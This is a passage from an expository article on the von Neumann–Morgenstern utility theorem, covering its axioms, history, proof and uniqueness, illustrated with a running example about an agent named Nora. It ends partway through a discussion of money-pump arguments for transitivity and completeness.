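# The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem and what it does and does not imply about an agent's utility function

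## What do the four axioms require?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, called axioms, then every possible outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average, weighted by probability. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities and the weighted average an expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists and philosophers have since drawn large conclusions from it, including some about welfare and morality. Whether those conclusions follow depends on exactly what the axioms require.

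### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

Suppose Nora can either watch a film at home this evening or enter a theatre's draw for returned tickets to a sold-out play. The theatre publishes the odds. If she wins, she sees the play, and if she loses, she walks home in the rain. She likes the play best, the film next and the wet walk least.

These are the *outcomes* A, B and C. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. "Nora sees the play" is therefore shorthand for a much longer description, which would include what she paid and whether her sister came along if she cares about those things.

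A *lottery* is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. The theatre's draw is a lottery, and so is the film, which has a single outcome with probability 1. The *mixture* pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If one entrant in four wins, the draw is 0.25A + 0.75C, and Nora ends the evening with either A or C, not part of each. The components of a mixture can themselves be lotteries.

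A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them (she finds them equally good), and A ≽ B means that she either prefers A or is indifferent. Scholars disagree about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another, and hold that this judgement explains what the agent chooses. Many economists instead identify preference with choice itself, a view known as revealed preference theory.

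### The axioms one by one

From here on the letters in the axioms can stand for any lotteries, sure outcomes included.

*Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

Nora violates completeness if she has no view about some pair of options. If she compares the play with a long phone call to an old friend, she may find neither better, yet not think them equal either. If she thought them exactly equal, adding a free drink to the play should make her prefer it, but here it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the weightier example of two more people in the world learning to read versus two more people living to sixty. Completeness is a real demand if preference is a judgement, but if preference just is choice, Nora cannot violate it, since she will end up doing something.

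*Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The standard violation of transitivity is a cycle. Nora might pick the play over the film because it is more ambitious, the film over dinner with a colleague because it is more restful, and the dinner over the play because it is cheaper. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* borrows a similar case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly. Each choice makes sense on its own, but together they leave him with no best option among the three.

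*Continuity*: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then for some p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B.

Nora would enter the draw if a win were nearly certain, and stay in with the film if a win were nearly impossible. Continuity requires some odds in between at which she is indifferent. The axiom can fail when C is much worse than rain, such as Nora being killed by a car on her way to the theatre. If she prefers the film to every mixture of the play and death, however small the chance of death, then no value of p makes her indifferent.

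Many people say they would never risk their life for ten dollars, however small the chance of dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which does risk their life for ten dollars. So people probably violate continuity more often in what they say than in what they do, though that does not settle whether violating it would be irrational.

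Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) uses a variant of the continuity axiom that Jensen published in 1967: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse. Given the other axioms, the two versions are equivalent. Both concern small changes in probability and involve no notion of one outcome being near another.

*Independence* requires that, for any lottery C and any probability p with 0 < p ≤ 1, A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C.

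Suppose Nora prefers the play to the film, but there is a 50% chance that her boss will keep her at work all evening, whatever she has planned. Independence requires her to prefer "the play, unless I have to work" to "the film, unless I have to work", because the two plans differ only in what she does if she is free.

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and Nora makes two separate choices, first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4.

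| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | wet walk | play | film |
| L2 | film | film | film |
| L3 | wet walk | play | wet walk |
| L4 | film | film | wet walk |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case with $2,500 in place of Nora's play, $2,400 in place of the film and $0 in place of the walk. Many people choose L2 over L1 because they see no reason to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for sure. They also choose L3 over L4, because they may get nothing either way and the slight extra risk of L3 seems worth it.

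Independence forbids the combination. Let M be the lottery that gives the play with probability 33/34 and the wet walk with probability 1/34. With B for the film and C for the walk,

L1 = 0.34M + 0.66B and L2 = 0.34B + 0.66B,

L3 = 0.34M + 0.66C and L4 = 0.34B + 0.66C.

Under independence, Nora's preference between two lotteries should not depend on the last column of the table, which is the same within each pair. So if she prefers L2 to L1, she prefers B to M, and she must then prefer L4 to L3.

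The words "if and only if" matter. Some presentations require only that A ≽ B imply pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Suppose Nora cares only about having *some* chance of seeing the play, so she is indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance of a seat and a certain seat, and ranks only the certain wet walk lower. Her preferences satisfy this weaker condition and the other three axioms, but no utilities can represent them, because a certain seat would need a higher expected utility than the one-in-a-million chance. The "if and only if" version rules out her preferences because it requires anyone who prefers the play to the walk to also prefer a certain seat to a 50% chance of one.

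### What the axioms leave to the agent

The four axioms restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, not which outcomes the agent prefers. Someone who loves wet walks and detests the theatre can satisfy them as easily as Nora can. The preferences don't have to be selfish either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives examples of someone who prefers giving money to charity to spending it on lavish dinners, or who would sacrifice their own life rather than let their child die. The symbol ≻ doesn't even have to stand for anyone's preference. Broome reads it as "is objectively better than", and the mathematics is the same.

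### What the set-up takes for granted

Some of the theorem's demands sit in the definitions, where they are easier to miss.

The axioms take probabilities as given. The theatre publishes its odds, and Nora accepts them. Most decisions come without published odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has weather records at best, and must judge how far to trust them. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms that don't require probabilities to be supplied. They govern preferences between acts whose results depend on which state of the world is actual, and an agent counts as thinking rain likelier than snow if she would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow. From such preferences Savage derived a unique probability function and a utility function, but he had to assume that the agent can rank some very strange acts, such as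 one that brings total bliss in every state, including those in which a meteor wipes out the human race.

The theory also reduces compound lotteries to simple ones. Suppose the theatre changes its rules, so that a first draw gives Nora a 50% chance of entering a second, and the second gives her a 50% chance of a seat. The theory treats this as equivalent to a single draw with a 25% chance of a seat. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this equivalence as a fifth axiom, Reduction, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions it as a technical assumption. Fishburn needs no separate axiom because he defines a lottery as an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, which makes the two-stage and one-stage draws the same lottery. Under all three treatments, the theory as it stands does not cover an agent who cares about the number of stages.

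It also makes no difference whether the chance comes from a coin, a roulette wheel or a drum of tickets, as long as the probabilities match. If Nora enjoys the suspense of a draw for its own sake, the lottery notation can't represent this unless the descriptions of the outcomes include the suspense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognized this difficulty and wrote that one could not formulate a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction at that level of the theory.

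Finally, the agent must rank every lottery over the things she ranks, including lotteries that nobody will ever offer her. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an agent who cares about peace in Syria and about playing the piano. She needs a preference between peace for certain and a lottery with a one-quarter chance of peace and a three-quarter chance of playing the piano.

### From Bernoulli to 1947

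The idea of averaging utilities is two centuries older than the theorem. Early probability theorists held that one should judge a gamble by its average payoff in money. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli described a game that made this rule look absurd. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ dollars (in modern terms) if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet most people would sell the right to play for a small sum.

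His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that each extra dollar matters less the more one already has. He took the value of wealth to be its logarithm and judged gambles by the expected value of that logarithm. By Fishburn's account, anyone but the very rich would then gladly sell the gamble for about $25 or $30. Gabriel Cramer had found a similar solution ten years earlier using square roots, which put the price at a little under $6.

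Both assumed that the value of money already had a definite size, and asserted without argument that one should average it. Economists later doubted that it had a size. The ordinalists, including Vilfredo Pareto, held that utility records only the order of a person's preferences, so any numbers in the right order will do. Comparing averages is then meaningless, because the result depends on which numbers one picks. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3 and beats an even chance of 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 preserves the order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and wins. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, expected utility had few supporters left in economics by the early 1940s.

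The solution was to start from preferences between gambles. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had found it in 1926, and von Neumann rediscovered it in a simpler form. For Bernoulli, the sum midway in utility between $0 and $100 is the one Nora prefers to $0 as strongly as she prefers $100 to it. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the sum she finds exactly as good as a coin toss between $0 and $100, so nobody has to measure how strong her preferences are. They stated the axioms in the 1944 edition and promised to publish a proof in a journal, but it appeared instead as an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

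### The book's own list

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book groups its conditions under three headings, 3:A to 3:C, rather than listing the four modern axioms. In these conditions, the letters u, v and w stand for "utilities", which are not yet numbers.

| Condition | Content | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 3:A:a | exactly one of u = v, u > v, u < v holds | completeness |
| 3:A:b | if u > v and v > w, then u > w | transitivity |
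| 3:B:a, 3:B:b | a mixture of a better and a worse thing lies between them | a consequence of independence |
| 3:B:c, 3:B:d | if w lies between u and v, some mixture of u and v lies below w and another above it | continuity |
| 3:C:a | the order in which one writes the parts of a mixture is irrelevant | part of the definition of a lottery |
| 3:C:b | a mixture inside a mixture equals a single one, with the probabilities multiplied | reduction |

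Independence is missing from the book's conditions because of what their letters stand for, and its absence confused people for years. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, a "utility" in these conditions is best understood as an indifference class, the set of all lotteries that the agent finds exactly as good as a given one. If Nora is indifferent between the film and a draw with a 60% chance of a seat, the two belong to one class, and the book uses a single letter for both.

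Mixing this indifference class half and half with another makes sense only if it doesn't matter which member of the class one picks. Since Nora finds the film and the 60% draw equally good, she must also find a mix of the film and a dinner as good as the same mix of the draw and that dinner. More generally, if A ∼ A′, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ pA′ + (1−p)C. This is the independence axiom stated for indifference. Together with suitable ordering and continuity conditions, it is equivalent to the version for strict preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it implicitly when they wrote "pu + (1−p)v" for a mixture of two classes.

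They compared the step to adding masses. If two stones have the same mass, either can replace the other on a scale without changing the total. Experiment has put this beyond dispute for stones, but the Allais choices show that the corresponding claim about preferences is not similarly established. The book hints at a defence when it remarks that the two branches of a lottery exclude each other and so cannot complement each other. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, but a lottery between the two never yields the pair.

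Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, spotted the hidden assumption in 1949, but hardly anyone noticed. Edmond Malinvaud's 1952 explanation cleared up the confusion. By then Jacob Marschak and John Nash had each stated independence as an explicit axiom, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), who traced letters and recollections from the period, think it plausible that Nash found the axiom on his own, and say plainly that von Neumann and Morgenstern should have stated it. The book's theorem is correct for indifference classes, so the omission was not a mathematical error. Marschak objected, as do Fishburn and Wakker, that the book started from these classes rather than from lotteries, which are what people actually compare.

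## How do the axioms produce a utility function, and how much of it do they fix?

With finitely many outcomes, one can prove the theorem by constructing the utility function. Suppose a lottery gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. An outcome's utility is the value of p at which the agent is indifferent between this lottery and getting that outcome for certain.

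Nora now has four possible evenings. In order of preference, they are the play (A), the film at home (B), an early night (C) and the wet walk (D).

### Building the function

Completeness lets Nora compare any two evenings, and transitivity stops her comparisons from running in a circle. A finite list therefore has a best member and a worst one, possibly with ties. For her they are A and D. (If she found all the outcomes equally good, independence would make all lotteries equally good too, and any constant function would represent her preferences.)

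We will measure everything else against mixtures of A and D, which works only if Nora always prefers the mixture with the higher chance of A. This preference requires the independence axiom. For example, suppose that one draw from a hundred numbered tickets settles both 0.8A + 0.2D and 0.3A + 0.7D.

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8A + 0.2D | play | play | wet walk |
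| 0.3A + 0.7D | play | wet walk | wet walk |

The two lotteries differ only on the fifty tickets in the middle. On the other fifty they both amount to the same lottery M, which is 0.6A + 0.4D. So the comparison is between 0.5A + 0.5M and 0.5D + 0.5M, and since Nora prefers A to D, independence requires her to prefer the former. The same trick works for any two probabilities p > q:

pA + (1−p)D = (p−q)A + (1−p+q)M

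qA + (1−q)D = (p−q)D + (1−p+q)M

Here M gives A with probability q/(1−p+q) and D otherwise. (If p is 1 and q is 0, there is no M, and the claim is just that A ≻ D.)

Continuity now supplies a point on the ruler for each outcome between A and D. Suppose Nora finds the film exactly as good as 0.8A + 0.2D, and the early night exactly as good as 0.3A + 0.7D. No other probability can match the film. If 0.7 matched it as well, transitivity would make her indifferent between a 70% and an 80% chance of the play, and she prefers the 80% chance. So each outcome has exactly one matching probability, and that is its utility:

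u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.8, u(C) = 0.3, u(D) = 0.

Jensen's version of continuity takes slightly more work, because it guarantees only that some mixture is better than the film and another is worse. The chances of A at which Nora prefers the mixture all lie above those at which she prefers the film, so some number p* marks the boundary. Suppose she preferred the mixture at p* to the film. By Jensen's axiom, she would still prefer it after a little more D was added. But the chance of A would then be below p*, which contradicts p* being the boundary. A parallel argument shows that she can't prefer the film to the mixture at p* either, so by completeness she is indifferent between them.

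What remains is to handle lotteries over the outcomes in between. Take 0.5B + 0.5C, a coin toss between the film and an early night. Independence allows substitution: one can replace B by the mixture that matches it, and then do the same with C, without making the lottery better or worse for Nora. (If B ∼ B′ but she preferred the lottery containing B, the "if and only if" in the axiom would force her to prefer B to B′.) So

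0.5B + 0.5C ∼ 0.5(0.8A + 0.2D) + 0.5(0.3A + 0.7D).

Reduction turns the right-hand side into a single draw. The chance of A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so Nora finds the coin toss exactly as good as 0.55A + 0.45D. But 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 is also the expected utility of the coin toss. The same holds for every lottery. If L gives outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then replacing each outcome by its matching mixture and multiplying out leaves a chance of A equal to

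p₁u(X₁) + … + pₙu(Xₙ),

which is the expected utility of L.

We can compare two lotteries by comparing these chances. The lottery 0.6A + 0.4D has an expected utility of 0.6, and the coin toss has 0.55. Nora prefers a 60% chance of A to a 55% chance, so by transitivity she prefers 0.6A + 0.4D to the coin toss, even though the coin toss would keep her dry for certain and the lottery has a 40% chance of leaving her in the rain. Her ranking of the four evenings and her two indifferences determine this preference, though she may never have thought about the choice.

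### What the preferences fix

The numbers 1 and 0 for the best and worst evenings were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 50 and subtracting 20 gives the four evenings utilities of 30, 20, −5 and −20. The lottery 0.6A + 0.4D now has an expected utility of 10 and the coin toss has 7.5, so the lottery still ranks higher. Replacing u with v = au + b, where a is above zero, is called a positive affine transformation. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the transformation never reverses a comparison.

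No other function will do. Let v be any function whose expected value ranks lotteries as Nora does. For each outcome X she is indifferent between X and the mixture of A and D that gives A with probability u(X). Both must therefore have the same expected value of v:

v(X) = u(X)v(A) + (1 − u(X))v(D) = [v(A) − v(D)]u(X) + v(D).

So v = au + b, where a = v(A) − v(D) and b = v(D). Since Nora prefers A to D, a is positive, which completes the proof of uniqueness.

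A transformation that keeps the outcomes in order can still get Nora's preferences between lotteries wrong. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.64, 0.09 and 0, which still ranks the four evenings correctly. But Nora prefers a coin toss between the film and the early night (expected utility 0.55) to one between the play and the wet walk (0.5), and the squares reverse that preference, averaging 0.365 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

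Subtracting one utility from another cancels b, and dividing one such difference by another cancels a, so ratios of differences are the same on every admissible scale. The step from the early night up to the film is 5/3 as large as the step from the wet walk up to the early night, whether computed as 0.5/0.3 or as 25/15. Such ratios describe preferences over gambles. This one means that Nora would find an early night exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/8 chance of the film and a 5/8 chance of the wet walk.

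Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained the idea with drinks. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can test whether the step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea by offering a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that will contain tea or milk, depending on a fair coin toss. If the person takes the coffee, the step from milk to coffee is larger. Pareto had already noticed that comparisons between utility differences would determine utility to this degree. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe such comparisons directly, but choices between a drink and a coin toss are easier to observe.

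Nora's preferences don't fix the sign of a utility, the zero point or the size of the unit. An early night has a utility of 0.3 on one scale and −5 on the other, so the minus sign doesn't mean that it is bad for her or worse than not existing. Nor is the film 2.67 times as good as the early night because 0.8/0.3 is 2.67, since the ratio is −4 on the other scale. Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit works the same way. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 °F, but a rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C on both scales.

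Von Neumann and Morgenstern made the same comparison with temperature. When people could tell only which of two bodies was warmer, any numbers in the right order would serve as temperatures. Gas thermometers left only the unit and the zero to choose, and thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought utility had reached the gas-thermometer stage, and they did not try to fix its zero or unit. They also warned that they had found no basis for comparing different people's utilities, which anyone who wants to add them up would need.

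### When there is no best outcome

The construction used a best and a worst outcome only for convenience. Suppose Nora could also see the play and then have drinks with the cast (X), and she finds the play alone exactly as good as an even chance of X or the wet walk. If we keep u(A) = 1 for the play and u(D) = 0 for the wet walk, then 1 = 0.5u(X) + 0.5 × 0, so u(X) = 2. Outcomes worse than the wet walk get negative numbers in the same way. If she finds the wet walk exactly as good as a 75% chance of the play and a 25% chance of walking home and catching flu, then walking home and catching flu has a utility of −3.

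The same construction works even if there are infinitely many outcomes and none is best, as long as each lottery involves only finitely many. Any finite set of outcomes that includes A and D has a best and a worst, so the proof above yields a utility function for it, which we can rescale so that A gets 1 and D gets 0. Any two functions rescaled this way agree on the outcomes they share, because a utility function is unique once the values of A and D are fixed.

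In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor went further and dropped lotteries altogether. They started from a *mixture set*, which is any set with an operation that combines two of its members x and y, in proportions λ and 1−λ, into another member. The operation has to obey three rules:

- mixing x and y with all the weight on x gives x;
- it makes no difference which of the two one writes first;
- mixing a mixture of x and y with more y gives the same result as one mixture of x and y with the weights on x multiplied together.

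Lotteries obey these rules, and so do points on a flat map, if mixing two points means moving part of the way along the line from one to the other.

Qin and Shubik (2015) restate Herstein and Milnor's axioms for preferences over such a set. The preferences must be complete and transitive. If x ∼ z, then an equal mixture of x and y must be as good as an equal mixture of z and y. This is the independence axiom, restricted to indifference and a 50% probability. Finally, for any x, y and z, the weights at which the mixture of x and y is at least as good as z must form a closed set, which is one that contains its own boundary, and so must the weights at which the mixture is at most as good as z. For example, if Nora finds the play-or-walk lottery at least as good as the film at an 81% chance of the play, at 80.1%, at 80.01% and so on, she must also find it at least as good at 80%.

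Herstein and Milnor derived from these axioms a utility function that gives each mixture the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, and that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If the options are points on a map, an agent who satisfies the axioms and is not indifferent among all the points must care only about how far a point lies in one direction, such as north. According to Denti's lecture notes *Expected Utility* (2015), the 1953 paper was meant to avoid assumptions about which lotteries are near which. The axioms need a notion of nearness only for the weights in a mixture, which are ordinary numbers.

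### Any function will do

The converse also holds. If an agent ranks lotteries with finitely many outcomes by the expected value of a function that gives each outcome a real number, its preferences satisfy all four axioms, whichever function it uses.

The proof takes a few lines. Write E(L) for the expected value of the function under lottery L. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. For independence, E(pA + (1−p)C) = pE(A) + (1−p)E(C), so

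E(pA + (1−p)C) − E(pB + (1−p)C) = p[E(A) − E(B)].

With p above zero, the left side is positive exactly when E(A) is greater than E(B). For continuity, suppose E(A) > E(B) > E(C). Then

p = [E(B) − E(C)] / [E(A) − E(C)]

lies strictly between 0 and 1 and makes pA + (1−p)C exactly as good as B.

At no point does the argument look at which numbers the outcomes have. Someone could assign them by rolling dice, and an agent who maximized the expected value of the result would satisfy the axioms as fully as Nora does. Nor does the function have to be smooth, or have an upper limit, or be a sum over the people in the outcome. Most disputes about what the theorem implies come back to this fact. Anyone who thinks that the four axioms forbid a certain real-valued utility function is mistaken, unless they add a further premise, and then that premise needs its own defence. (Lotteries with infinitely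 many outcomes are a separate matter, because their expected utility can be infinite or undefined.)

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, confirmed the result using Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. They prove that, for any finite, non-empty set of outcomes, preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some function's expected value represents them. They also warn readers about names, calling the function on outcomes a Bernoulli utility function and keeping von Neumann's name for the expected value it gives to a lottery. Many economists use the terms this way, while others use "VNM utility" for the function on outcomes.

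Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used a different proof assistant, Lean, and included uniqueness. But Li's continuity axiom is too strong, because it changes Jensen's condition to let the middle lottery be tied with the best one. If the play is both the best and the middle lottery, and the wet walk is the worst, the axiom requires some mixture of the play and the walk to be better than the play, while independence requires every such mixture to be worse. Only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both, so Li's existence theorem covers only that agent. Applying the axiom only when the middle lottery lies strictly between the other two fixes the problem. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms it is given, but people still have to check that those are the axioms they intended.

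### "Practically defined"

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the disputed averaging rule from a few modest conditions on preference. They worried that they had proved too much, and that the conditions might already assume the rule. They replied that they had "practically defined" utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

Bernoulli assumed that the value of wealth had a size before anyone averaged it. The proof above starts with no such quantity. The film's utility of 0.8 is the probability at which Nora would swap the film for a draw, and the utilities average correctly because the construction defines them so that they do. The theorem therefore gives no reason to average some other quantity chosen beforehand, such as pleasure or money.

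Even the averaging is partly a matter of convenience. Ranking lotteries by the square of their expected utility, on the scale from 0 to 1, would give exactly Nora's preferences, because squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers. This method is clumsier, since the square of an expected utility is not in general the expected value of any utilities assigned to the outcomes. The utility function is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation only among functions whose expected values rank the lotteries.

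The definition also explains their remark, quoted earlier, that a "specific utility of gambling" leads to contradiction. Suppose Nora enjoys suspense, so that any real gamble is worth 0.1 more to her than its expected utility. A lottery with a 95% chance of the play and a 5% chance of the film is then worth 0.95 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 1.09, while the play for certain is worth 1. She therefore prefers the lottery to the play, even though she prefers the play to the film, which violates independence. A smaller bonus leads to the same violation if the chance of the film is small enough.

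Nora is a plausible figure, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did not deny that such people exist. They thought that the rule for compound lotteries came closest to excluding a taste for gambling, and that the rule was plausible unless one had a much more refined psychology than economists then had. In *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, Royden, Suppes and Walsh designed an experiment to measure the taste in individuals and predict their later choices from it. Few later theorists modeled it, and *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* attributes this to a problem like the one in Nora's case. If preferences remain transitive, a utility of gambling leads people to violate stochastic dominance, the principle that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a lottery. Most theorists regarded that principle as a minimum requirement of rationality.

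Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, complained that people often misread VNM utilities because they forget that the theory leaves out the pleasure or displeasure of gambling itself. The theory does allow for ordinary caution about a gamble's results. Suppose Nora would give up a guaranteed $50 only for at least a 70% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, then $50 has utility 0.7. She may benefit less from the second $50 than from the first, or she may benefit equally from both but still want better than even odds before risking $50. Her utility function is the same in both cases, so the 0.7 alone doesn't show how much the money benefits her.

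## Why should a rational agent satisfy the axioms?

The theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, then the expected value of some utility function ranks lotteries as she does. If she violates an axiom, it follows only that no utility function represents her preferences in this way, which she may not consider a problem. Anyone who tells her to maximize expected utility must also argue that rationality requires the axioms, because the theorem does not prove this.

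That claim is about how preferences fit together. In her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Lara Buchak adapts an example from Savage about a man who pays $200 extra for a new car with a radio, though he wouldn't pay that much to have one installed in a car without one. To satisfy the axioms, he must either decide that the radio isn't worth $200 or become willing to pay that much for the installation, and either change will do. The axioms require only that he maximize the expected value of *some* utility function.

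Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, but preferences are neither true nor false, so a defender of the axioms must find some other defect in preferences that violate them. The usual candidate is vulnerability to a *money pump*, a series of offers that leads an agent, acting on her own preferences, to pay for something she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends three of the axioms this way. For continuity, which also faces separate objections, he finds only something that is almost a money pump.

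He thinks preferences are already irrational if they would force someone into irrationality in some possible situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. Buchak describes a similar idea, on which the lost money is a symptom of the agent valuing the same thing differently depending on whether it comes as one package or as separate trades.

### Transitivity

Gustafsson's opening example is set in 1955. A candidate for a university post has three possible contracts:

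- A, a full professorship at $5,000;
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500;
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

He prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He starts with A. For a bribe of $20 the dean swaps it for C, for another $20 swaps C for B, and for a third $20 swaps B for A. The candidate now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

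The obvious reply is that he should anticipate the later offers. If he knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers, he can use backward induction, working out his last choice first and reasoning back from there. At the third offer he would pay to swap B for A, so accepting the second offer would leave him with A and $60 less. Refusing the second offer would leave him with C and $20 less, which he prefers, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets him C for $20, which he prefers to keeping A, so he accepts it and pays only once.

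Gustafsson accepts this reply. According to a forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, such arguments treat each choice as the agent's last, and that is a fair criticism of the dean's first scheme. But a different order of offers exploits people who plan ahead. The candidate again starts with A, and this time accepting any offer ends the meeting.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
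|---|---|---|
| 1 | he keeps A and pays $20 | the dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | he gets B for free | the dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | he gets C for free | he keeps A for free |

At the third offer he would take C, which he prefers to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A less $20. If $20 is small enough, he still prefers A less $20 to B, so he pays. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but he foresees that refusing the first would leave him with B. In a longer version of the scheme, Gustafsson raises the price above $1,000,000.

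The candidate's one way out is to resolve at the start to refuse every offer and then do so, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. But at the third offer he must turn down C in favour of A, although he prefers C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences to honour an earlier plan seems to defy the notion of preference. If he cares about keeping to plans, his preferences should already reflect that. Gustafsson relies on a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, according to which only the options an agent can still reach should affect her choice.

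Some philosophers reject transitivity itself. Larry Temkin argues that different features can matter in different comparisons. Speed might matter most between a first car and a second, safety between the second and a third, and beauty between the third and the first. Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so judgements about which car is better can't form a cycle. The money pump works on a cycle of preferences whatever produced it, so someone who sides with Temkin still has to choose between paying the dean and acting against a preference.

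Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose someone cares only about how her coffee tastes. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Gustafsson turns this into a cycle with three gambles. One of three events will happen, and each gamble assigns a cup to each event.

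| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| G3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

In the first two events she finds the cups from G1 and G2 equally good, and in the third she prefers the cup from G1. So G1 is never worse and sometimes better, and she should prefer it. By the same reasoning she should prefer G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. The result is even stranger if the three events are equally likely, because each gamble then gives a one-third chance of each cup, which makes them all the same lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework.

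### Completeness

Nora had no preference between seeing a play and phoning an old friend. She still had none when the play came with a free drink, though she preferred the play with the drink to the play alone. By the *small-improvement argument*, she wasn't indifferent between the play and the call. If she had been, and her preferences were transitive, she would have preferred the play with the drink to the call. Gustafsson calls this lack of preference without indifference a *preferential gap*.

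Nora may have a preference that she hasn't discovered yet, but this is less plausible when she knows both options well and thinking longer doesn't help.

The simplest argument for completeness is that people have to choose anyway. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, quoted by Stefánsson in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, finds the axiom compelling for this reason. But Nora can pick the phone call without thinking it better. The theorem also requires preferences between all lotteries, most of which nobody will ever face. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, partly because a person might feel unable to reach an honest decision about such remote cases. Gustafsson replies that a preference need only be a disposition to rank two options if one came to compare them, just as a pocket calculator can add any pair of numbers it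 gets without storing every sum. This answers the worry about remote cases but doesn't help with Nora, who has made the comparison and found no ranking.

Gaps in her preferences can lead her to lose money. Suppose she holds a ticket for the play and has no preference between the play and the phone call, even if the play comes with a $5 loss. A friend offers her the phone call in exchange for the ticket, then offers the ticket back in exchange for the phone call and $5. She has no preference against either trade. If she accepts both, she has her ticket and $5 less.

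Gustafsson acknowledges that nothing forces Nora to accept. He even argues that she should refuse the first swap as a precaution, since it might leave her with something worse than the free ticket and can't leave her with anything she prefers to it. But he then uses the same precaution to build a money pump that does force her. Nora starts with the ticket, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

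| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the play, $5 poorer | offer 2 |
| 2 | the play, $10 poorer | offer 3 |
| 3 | the phone call, free | offer 4 |
| 4 | the phone call, $5 poorer | the play, free |

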